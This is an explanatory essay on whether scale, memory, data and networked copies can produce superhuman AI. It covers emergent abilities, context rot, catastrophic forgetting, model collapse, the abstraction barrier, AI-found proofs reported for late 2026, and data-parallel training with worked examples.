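In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the skill improves gradually.

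When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement with size looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence on BIG-bench involved just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. By choosing a harsh enough score, they could make ordinary image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly too.

Their explanation does not cover everything. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and compared their abilities at the same loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when scores gave partial credit. Models of different sizes crossed the threshold at about the same loss, which suggests that these abilities depend on how well a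 model has learned to predict text, regardless of its size.

Gradual improvement can also produce real, sudden jumps in usefulness. An engineer who needs to know the load on a bridge gets little benefit from a program that usually gets nine of the ten digits right. The evidence no longer supports the idea that large networks regularly acquire abilities without gradual improvement beforehand, but researchers still find it hard to predict from a model's loss when it will become good enough for a particular task. The scaling laws forecast that loss, which is the average error on text, but forecasting intelligence also requires knowing how the loss relates to ability, which is much less well understood.

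### Size and the other causes of progress

AI systems can now do things that were far beyond any model of Chinchilla's time. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Not all of this progress came from larger networks.

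Some of the progress comes from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these reduce the compute needed threefold each year, though the figure may be closer to sixfold for modern models. The reduction comes mostly from many small changes. Chinchilla was an advance of this kind, since it got better results than Gopher from the same compute. Ord objects that such improvements only lower the compute needed at the start and don't change the steepness of the curve. Even so, a threefold reduction every year compounds to a factor of about 59,000 in a decade.

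Reinforcement learning is another cause. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In 80,000 Hours' interview, Ord describes how AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way by playing against itself, and became far better than the best human players. Reinforcement learning matters for superintelligence because it rewards a better answer even if nobody has ever written it down, while training a model only to imitate text gives it no direct reward for doing better than the people who wrote the text. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in games, mathematics and programming.

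Models can also reason for longer before they answer, without any increase in their number of parameters. Ord compares this to giving an employee time to draft, criticise and revise a report instead of having them dictate it in one go. A chart OpenAI published in 2024 shows its o1 model's accuracy on difficult school mathematics problems rising steadily as the model uses more compute on each answer.

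The horizontal axis of that chart is logarithmic, so each equal step up in accuracy requires several times more compute. A summary of Ord's work in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, warns that such charts can be highly misleading. Developers pay for a larger training run once, apart from the somewhat higher cost of running a larger model, but they pay for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. By Ord's estimate, replacing a tenfold increase in training compute with longer reasoning makes each use about ten times as expensive. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a single puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

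But the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. At the average rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about a dollar in under four years. Genewein and colleagues point out that such price drops also reflect competition and more efficient ways of serving many users, so they don't measure better algorithms alone. The drops do show that the amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is not fixed, though the comparison with neuron counts might suggest it is.

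### A test of unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test because knowing a lot of text helps little with it. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. At that point a sceptic could reasonably have said that years of scaling had barely improved the ability to learn something new.

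Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, he reports in another post from that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Larger networks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training compute would increase only about two and a half times in eight months at the fourfold yearly growth that Ord reports. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that this would cut the reducible loss by about a quarter at most, even if all the extra compute went into predicting text. That alone seems unlikely to take a model from under 1% to 70%, though a threshold effect might account for some of the jump. Companies do not publish enough about their models to show how much size, reinforcement learning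 and longer reasoning each contributed.

One comparison does hold the model constant. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard setup. The number of parameters cannot explain that difference. What a system can do evidently depends partly on how engineers connect the network to the task, just as what a person can do depends partly on having a pen and paper.

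### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general case for scale in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that for 70 years researchers had kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but eventually held progress back. General methods that could use ever more computing power worked better in the end, and the lesson is bitter because this makes much of the researchers' cleverness look wasted. It happened in chess and Go, and also in speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook systems that relied on expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

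Language models, which came to dominate AI soon afterwards, fit the pattern well. According to Forethought's essay, most researchers before the 2020s were looking for new designs and thought it simplistic to expect scale to provide everything intelligence requires.

However, computing power achieves little if a program uses it to try every possibility. A typical position in Go allows about 250 moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 250. Even with ten billion times as much compute, such a program could look only about four moves further. AlphaGo Zero succeeded because its network learned, over nearly five million games against itself, which moves were worth considering, so it could ignore almost all the others.

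This is an objection to the idea that size is enough, but not to Sutton, who recommended search and learning because they are good ways to turn compute into results. Engineers had to find methods that keep improving with scale before adding hardware could help much, and a better method can help more than a great deal of extra hardware.

There are probably better methods still to find. People become generally intelligent without reading anything like the whole internet, which Ord takes as proof that more efficient learning is possible. If someone discovered how to make computers learn this efficiently, they could use the data centres that companies have already built for today's wasteful methods, and AI might then improve much faster than existing scaling laws predict.

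## What do more memory and more data add?

The argument from size treats experience as a resource that machines can have in far greater amounts than people. A large language model already trains on more words than a person would hear in a thousand lifetimes, and it can search data stores far bigger than any human memory. How much intelligence this adds depends on how well a machine can use what it has stored, and on whether it can go beyond what people have written down.

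### Weights, context and outside stores

A model's weights hold what it learned in training, such as grammar, facts and ways of reasoning, but they have no room for the whole training text. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could store about 32 gigabytes, or roughly half a percent of its training text. Weights therefore tend to keep patterns that recur and lose details that appeared once. When asked about a lost detail, a model may give a plausible but false answer. Developers usually freeze the weights after training, so the weights contain nothing about later events.

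The context window holds the text of the current task, such as a user's question, documents and the model's own notes. The model can work from the exact words of this text because each token can draw on all the earlier ones. This takes a lot of computation, since ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens. The contents disappear when the session ends, unless something saves them.

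An outside store can be as large as its owner likes. A program searches it for passages that seem relevant and copies the best matches into the context window. Genewein and colleagues describe this as virtually infinite memory with perfect recall, and operators can update the store without retraining the model. But the search still has to find the right passages. If a lawyer asks whether any two of 10,000 contracts conflict, no single passage contains the answer, and the search may miss the two conflicting clauses if each looks harmless on its own.

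### What happens as the context fills

Models often get less accurate as the context gets longer, a problem researchers call context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. All but one did worse with the longer context, and the exception scored under 30% both times. MiniMax M2, which came second at the longer length, fell from 95% to 89%. For most models, fabrication increased:

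| Model | Fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens | Fabrication rate at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% |

Greater size did not prevent the decline. A model with 405 billion parameters fell from 12th place to 17th, behind several much smaller models.

A model can also find the right information and still fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) inserted essays as filler between the evidence for a problem and the question. On one task, Llama3-8B's accuracy started at 96% and dropped by 59%, while its ability to repeat the evidence exactly dropped by only 8%. Accuracy still fell when the experimenters hid the filler from the model, which suggested that length itself caused the drop.

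*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this. In a simple lookup task with 32,000 tokens, leaving the filler visible did no harm, but hiding it reduced accuracy by 46 percentage points, so hiding text seems to disrupt a model by itself. Adding one competing statement, which gave a different answer to the same question, multiplied the loss by between 9 and 110, and more such statements made it worse. An assistant that keeps every draft and cancelled plan will collect many competing statements, so deleting old material may help it more than a bigger context window would. However, looking up a value is easier than reasoning with it, and length may still matter for harder tasks.

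Two remedies look promising. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) found that most models' lookup accuracy fell rapidly beyond tens of thousands of tokens, and proposed splitting long inputs into shorter pieces. This suits tasks that don't require connecting distant parts of the text, so it would not help the lawyer much. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that selects a small part of a huge memory to attend to. Its score for answering questions fell only from 4.02 to 3.67 as the memory grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million (about 75 million words, or several hundred long novels), while the score of the standard model it was built on had collapsed by 512,000. But these questions mostly tested whether the model could find an answer, which is easier than drawing a conclusion from all the text together.

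Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact losses are probably out of date. The experiments still show that a model can accept much more text than it can use.

### Learning after training

People who learn to drive do not forget how to swim, but under ordinary training a neural network can lose old skills as it learns new ones, because the same weights contribute to many skills. If a network is trained on chess and then only on Go, the changes that improve its Go will also alter weights it relied on for chess, and the training no longer includes chess examples to correct the damage. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means adding new knowledge and skills without it.

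Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, made the most important weights harder to change. While learning a new task, their network minimises

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old skill depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. A weight with an Fᵢ near zero can change freely, while one with a large Fᵢ stays close to its old value. The method helped a network learn several Atari games one after another, but every protected skill leaves the weights less free to change for the next one. Developers can also mix old examples in with the new ones, which works well but requires training on the old material again.

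Genewein and colleagues still listed continual learning as a large open problem in 2026. Bouchard (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* that Hassabis named it in December 2025 as one of the capabilities missing for AGI.

An agent can write notes to an outside store and read them later. This works well for facts, such as a client's address, but less well for skills, just as a page of tips does not turn a beginner into a good pianist. Models can pick up some skills from examples in their context, but they have to relearn them in every session, and the examples take up space.

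### Memory and intelligence in people

A few people can remember what they did on almost any day of their adult lives. LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012) studied 11 of them in *Behavioral and Neuroanatomical Investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*. The 11 were far better than a comparison group at recalling personal and public events and their dates, but did about the same on most standard laboratory memory tests.

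They don't seem to be much better at thinking either. LePort and colleagues (2017) later tested them on attention, verbal fluency, planning and visual working memory, and found only modest advantages on a few tests. Their memories are also fallible. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) gave 20 of them tasks designed to produce false memories, such as studying a list of related words and then judging whether a similar word had been on it. They formed false memories about as often as other people.

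Recalling thousands more days evidently does not make a person much more intelligent, but these studies are small and concern one kind of memory. Working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, correlates quite strongly with scores on reasoning tests. A model's closest equivalent is its context window. If machines resemble people in this respect, a context window that a model can use reliably should add more to its intelligence than a larger store of information.

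### A child's words and a model's tokens

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 10,000 times as many. A child would need more than 130,000 years to hear that many words. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times what a child hears by 13.

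Part of this gap is misleading, because much of a model's training goes into learning things a child doesn't know, such as contract law and how to write in forty languages. Learning grammar seems to take much less text. The winning design in the first BabyLM competition was trained on 100 million words, and it beat some models trained on trillions in the competition's tests.

Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the text used to train Llama 3.1. But much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, and blind children learn to speak well without any of it. The amount of visual data therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

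Other explanations are that evolution has given children a head start and that children can learn by acting. A child who wonders whether a cup will bounce can drop it, and one who uses a word wrongly may be corrected within seconds. Text contains the results of other people's experiments, usually without the failures, and it was not chosen to fill the gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

A machine trained on 10,000 times as many words therefore does not have 10,000 times as much useful experience, because it learns much less from each word. But if developers found the more efficient way of learning that Ord thinks is possible, a machine could apply it to everything people have ever published.

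### The shortage of human text

If models continue to need so much text, the supply may run out. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They adjusted this figure for low-quality text and for training on good text several times. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. An earlier version of their paper predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, so such dates are uncertain.

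Increasing Chinchilla's training text 100-fold, as in the worked example of scaling, would use almost half of the text in the central estimate. Another 100-fold increase would be impossible. Genewein and colleagues consider it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that would improve them, although supplies of pictures, sound and especially video may last longer.

Developers can get more from the text they have. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They trained repeatedly on the same text, discouraged the weights from growing too large, and combined several separately trained models. They estimated that this could match the standard method with about a fifth of the data. They used only 200 million tokens, so the saving might not be as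 large for a leading model. Even if it were, it would only delay a shortage of text.

### Training on machine output

Models can write unlimited text, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained a second model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

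When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one article in a thousand mentions a particular village, and a model reproduces that rate perfectly. If it writes 1,000 articles, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the village (0.999 to the power of 1,000). In that case, the next model never learns that the village exists, and no later generation can recover it. Real models also make errors, which their successors learn as facts.

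The experiment is a poor guide to what developers do, because each generation replaced almost all the human text with machine text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data, the models deteriorated much less. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if developers keep all the old data and add the new text to it. In a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is n times the original error if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the original if the datasets accumulate.

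To improve a model and not just avoid collapse, new data has to contain something the model did not already know, which usually means checking the data. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) had a model attempt mathematics and programming problems many times, then trained it on only the answers that passed a check. This worked better than training on human solutions alone. With this method, a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts can learn from its rare successes.

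Self-play, which made AlphaGo Zero superhuman at Go, works in a similar way, because the rules decide who has won. Simulations can provide experience of many other situations. Genewein and colleagues describe DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large number of automatically generated tasks. They also expect useful data from the millions of people who use AI systems every day. They conclude that the shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it, since more computing power can produce more such data.

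This is convincing where a computer can easily check results, but less so for deciding whether a drug is safe or a law will reduce poverty. No simulator of the human body or of a society is accurate enough to replace real-world tests, and a model trained in a bad simulator learns what works there, which may not work in reality.

### The abstraction barrier

Even an unlimited supply of data might leave a model confined to ideas that people already have. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them over centuries, whereas language models receive these concepts ready-made. The models may be very good at combining them without being able to form a new one from raw observations.

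Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as many tokens as today's models, but with scientific knowledge that stops before Newton. They think it highly improbable that it would reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but the example sets a standard that no person has met. Getting from Newton to Einstein took humans over two centuries, new instruments and thousands of researchers. A fairer test would give a machine the books and observations available to Newton and ask for Newton's next step.

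Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis has suggested a test more like this. A developer would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's law. The remaining step was still enormous, but Einstein took it with most of the same material the system would have.

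Some researchers have tried versions of this. *Can AI achieve "Einstein-style" scientific breakthroughs?* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on reporting by Nature, describes a model that Michael Hla trained only on texts from before 1900. When Hla gave it evidence about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. But it mostly imitated the language of old physics without making progress. Another team's model, with a cut-off of 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some of the texts were misdated. Success on such a test would be hard to trust unless the developer had removed all material from after the cut-off.

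A model failed more clearly in a more controlled experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues. They gave it data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but, according to Zhang, it came up with a different law for each system, all of them wrong. It had found patterns that worked locally but missed the one law that explained them all.

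In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect such failures. Deduction works out the consequences of given assumptions, and induction finds general rules in many observations. Zahavy argues that general relativity required abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling, because there was too little data for induction and deduction cannot supply the assumptions it starts from. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not have proposed them. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests a model of the physical world in which a machine can run something like Einstein's thought experiments.

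If the barrier is real, it limits how much superintelligence could gain from reading alone. Genewein and colleagues add that a machine would have to test new physical concepts in the world, where it must wait for chemical reactions to finish. They also note that many AI systems working together might still far exceed human abilities, even if each were limited to human concepts.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

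OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and, on 6 October 2026, released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the rest proved general statements.

They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In the version that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz uses, the problem is a list of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The conjecture is that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve many other problems that researchers believe have no fast solution.

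Proofs of this kind rely on codes, which write a value as a much longer string so that a few random checks can reveal whether someone has cheated. Researchers had tried for years to make two standard codes work, the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published the message in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She also compared the proof to the work of aliens and complained that the paper presenting it was almost unreadable.

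After several weeks of study with other experts, Moshkovitz described the code more calmly. In the summary of a talk in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she still considers the code the main innovation but calls it "Hadamard with a noise test". Human inventions, too, often come to look like variations on familiar ideas once people understand them, so this description does not make the code any less new.

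An even more famous result followed a little over six weeks later. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the difference between this count and the best smooth estimate to something on the order of a million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four separate checks of all this code, which found no errors.

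Other results followed within days. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ. This problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and mathematicians had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the 1970s. OpenAI also proved that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power of exactly 9/4. In October it had found a method this fast, using a completely different approach from earlier methods. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says the November proof that no method can be faster surprised him even more, because he had expected any such lower bound to be almost as hard to prove as P versus NP.

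These results refute the claim that a system trained largely on human text can only repeat or slightly rearrange it. Nobody had written down the new code or the new way of multiplying. Both arguably still combine existing ideas, but so does most human mathematics. Leech and colleagues describe an AI proof from October, which established part of the Riemann hypothesis, as mainly a way of making two existing methods compatible, yet number theorists had wanted the result for generations. If combining human ideas can achieve this much, an abstraction barrier might leave plenty of room for superhuman ability below it.

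The results are weaker evidence about forming concepts from raw data. People had already stated the problems precisely, often decades earlier, and defined every term in them. Lean could check the proofs without any experiment. Einstein, by contrast, had to decide that the equal effects of gravity and acceleration needed explaining, invent the terms of the explanation, and wait until 1919 for astronomers to measure starlight bending around the Sun. A model could excel at this kind of proof and still fail Hassabis's test.

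In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the general approach and steered Claude towards a setting where two quite different ideas might be combined. Claude then found many of the decisive steps and moved well ahead of him. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once someone has pointed it in a promising direction than of whether it would have picked that direction itself.

However, the line between solving problems and forming concepts is not sharp. Évariste Galois was trying to find out which equations have solutions of a certain form when he developed the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists now use widely. An AI proof could contain an idea of the same kind. According to Zhang, Mullainathan saw a modest example in May 2026, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. He called the disproof a genuine conceptual advance because the system had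 introduced some small new abstractions, though he added that it still drew on ideas from the existing literature.

The best sign that a new concept is important would be mathematicians using it on problems unrelated to the original one. This may take a while for the Riemann proof. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove itself. Aaronson expects people will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas in their own terms, and AI systems will have produced many more proofs by then.

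## Can networked machines pool what each has learned?

A surgeon who has trained for ten years cannot copy the skill into a colleague's brain. If machines can copy learned skills to one another, a network of them could gain experience far faster than any single member.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that digital machines can pool what they learn because their software does not depend on a particular piece of hardware. Thousands of identical copies of a model can run on different computers, study different data, and then average the changes each would make to its weights, so that every copy benefits from what the others studied. This requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. A brain uses much less energy, but its knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own cells and is lost when they die. No synapse in one brain has an exact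 counterpart in another, so people have to teach by getting others to imitate what they say and do, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

### How much faster than speech?

In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. Speech is far slower. Researchers in Lyon recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so every language conveys about 39 bits per second. At that rate, a trillion bits would take about 810 years of non-stop talking.

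Everyday conversation conveys even less, because listeners can guess much of it from context. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from roughly the previous half minute of talk. They found an average of about four bits per word and 13 bits per second. At that rate, the 810 years would become about 2,400.

A link between data centres that carries five billion bits per second could send a trillion bits in 200 seconds, nearly 130 million times as fast as reading aloud. Hinton said in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* that digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", which is a conservative estimate by this measure.

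The comparison makes the machines look better than they are, though, because much of a weight update is not knowledge. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long-distance fibre. When the link added random noise as strong as the update itself, it made little difference to how well a small language model learned early in its training. Spoken words can draw on everything the listener already knows, so "The bridge is closed", which conveys perhaps 16 bits, can save someone an hour's drive.

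Speech conveys skills less well than facts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that the eye sends the brain about ten million bits per second, while a person's total behaviour amounts to only about ten bits per second. Critics of the second figure argue that it omits the unconscious control of movement, which in their view carries most of the information a person handles. If they are right, a surgeon could not put into words much of what their hands have learned, whereas copying a machine's weights would transfer such skills along with everything else it had learned.

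### How copies learn together

Developers already train large models in the way Hinton describes, and call it data-parallel training:

1. Put a copy of the same weights on each of several groups of chips.
2. Give each copy a different batch of data, from which it computes a gradient, the list of small changes that would reduce its loss.
3. Average the gradients from all the copies.
4. Apply this average to every copy, so that all of them stay identical.
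5. Repeat with new batches.

Suppose a model with one weight, w, predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by w. Copy A sees a one-kilometre ride that cost $3, and copy B sees a two-kilometre ride that cost $4. If the loss is the squared error, each copy computes a change to w of 2 × distance × (actual fare − predicted fare). With w starting at 1, copy A computes 2 × 1 × (3 − 1) = 4, and copy B computes 2 × 2 × (4 − 2) = 8. The average is 6. Training programs take small steps, so both copies add a tenth of the average to w, which becomes 1.6.

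| Round | Shared weight | A's change | B's change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.9 | −0.4 | 0.75 |

The weight settles at 2.2, the best compromise between the two rides. Copy A has learned from the longer ride without processing it. But a single model that processed both rides before each update would have ended up with the same weight. Data-parallel training therefore makes one model learn faster rather than producing several models that have learned different things.

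Sharing can make learning much faster. A single copy that read 4,096 tokens per update, at one update per second, would take 116 years to get through Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens. At the same pace, 4,096 copies reading different passages would take about ten days. This supports Hinton's claim that such sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Averaging also dilutes rare experience. If one copy in a thousand learns that a bridge is closed, its gradient makes up only a thousandth of the averaged update, and the other 999 may push the weights in different directions. The model might need to train on the fact many times before it retains it. A short message to the other copies would work better for a single urgent fact.

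### When more copies stop helping

A gradient from a few examples is like a poll of a few voters. Asking more people makes the result more accurate, but once a poll has reached 100,000 voters, another 100,000 will hardly change it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this:

progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + N/B)

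B is the batch size, the total number of examples the copies use for one update. N is the noise scale, which is larger when examples would change the weights in very different directions.

| Batch size | Progress per update, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the noise scale | 9% |
| Equal to the noise scale | 50% |
| 10 times the noise scale | 91% |
| 100 times the noise scale | 99% |

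A larger batch therefore shortens training but uses more data. The critical batch size, which is about equal to the noise scale, balances the two. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of updates. Getting within 10% of the minimum number of updates would take 11 times the minimum number of examples.

McCandlish and colleagues derived the formula from several unrealistic assumptions, and later work suggests that it predicts the limit poorly. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly. They took saved versions of two language models from various points in training, continued training each one with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not make the loss worse. This limit, the critical batch size, started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around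 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

The two models had one billion and seven billion parameters, yet their limits were similar. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) likewise found that the limit grows with the amount of training data but hardly at all with model size. Making a model larger without adding training data would therefore not let it learn from many more copies at once.

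Better methods can raise the limit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared AdamW, a standard method for turning gradients into weight changes, with a newer one called Muon. A model with 72 billion parameters reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, even though the Muon run used batches twice as large.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to copies gaining their own experience, because each copy attempts problems and learns from the results. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. With 64 to 1,024 problems per update, the model learned about the same amount from each attempt, but this pattern did not hold at 2,048 or 4,096. They adjusted only the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each update, so more careful tuning might extend the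 range.

If each copy reads one long document, Hinton's "thousands" of copies is thus about as many as one update can use at present. Millions of copies would mostly repeat what others had already contributed. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if current trends last another decade, the number of AI instances developers can run could grow by a factor larger than the world's population. Pooling the experience of that many copies in a single set of weights would bring steeply diminishing returns.

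The limit depends on how varied the experience is. McCandlish and colleagues found that useful batch sizes were tens of thousands of images for image recognition but millions of game steps for agents playing the video game Dota 2, and they expect higher limits for more complex tasks. Copies that worked in hospitals, courts and factories would presumably change the weights in more varied ways than copies reading web pages. A network might then benefit from far more copies, though McCandlish and colleagues did not test this.

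### Why copies have to stay similar

Copies could avoid constant communication by learning separately and averaging their weights at the end. In the taxi example, copy A would settle on a weight of 3 and copy B on 2, and merging them would give 2.5. With that weight, the squared errors for the two rides add up to 1.25. Averaging after every update instead leads the copies to a weight of 2.2, which lowers the total to 0.80.

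Merging can fail much more badly in networks with several layers. A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second will multiply it by four if both weights are 2, and also if both are −2. Averaging these two networks sets both weights to zero, so the merged network outputs zero whatever the input. Similarly, the same skill can depend on different units in different copies of a large network, so averaging two good models may produce a useless one. Copies that start from the same weights and communicate often are much less likely to drift this far apart.

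Even small differences between copies of a model can build up. In one of Reddy's simulations, four sites trained a tiny network and exchanged compressed updates through a hub. The hub applied the exact update to its own copy of the model, while the sites applied the compressed one. After 40 rounds, the loss was only 1.8% higher than with a perfect link, but after 640 rounds it was 86% higher. When the hub applied the same compressed update as the sites, the extra loss disappeared.

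Models with different architectures can't average their weights, because a weight in one has no counterpart in the other. One model can still train on the other's answers, but this is closer to teaching than to Hinton's kind of sharing. So two companies with differently built models couldn't pool what the models have learned just by connecting their data centres.

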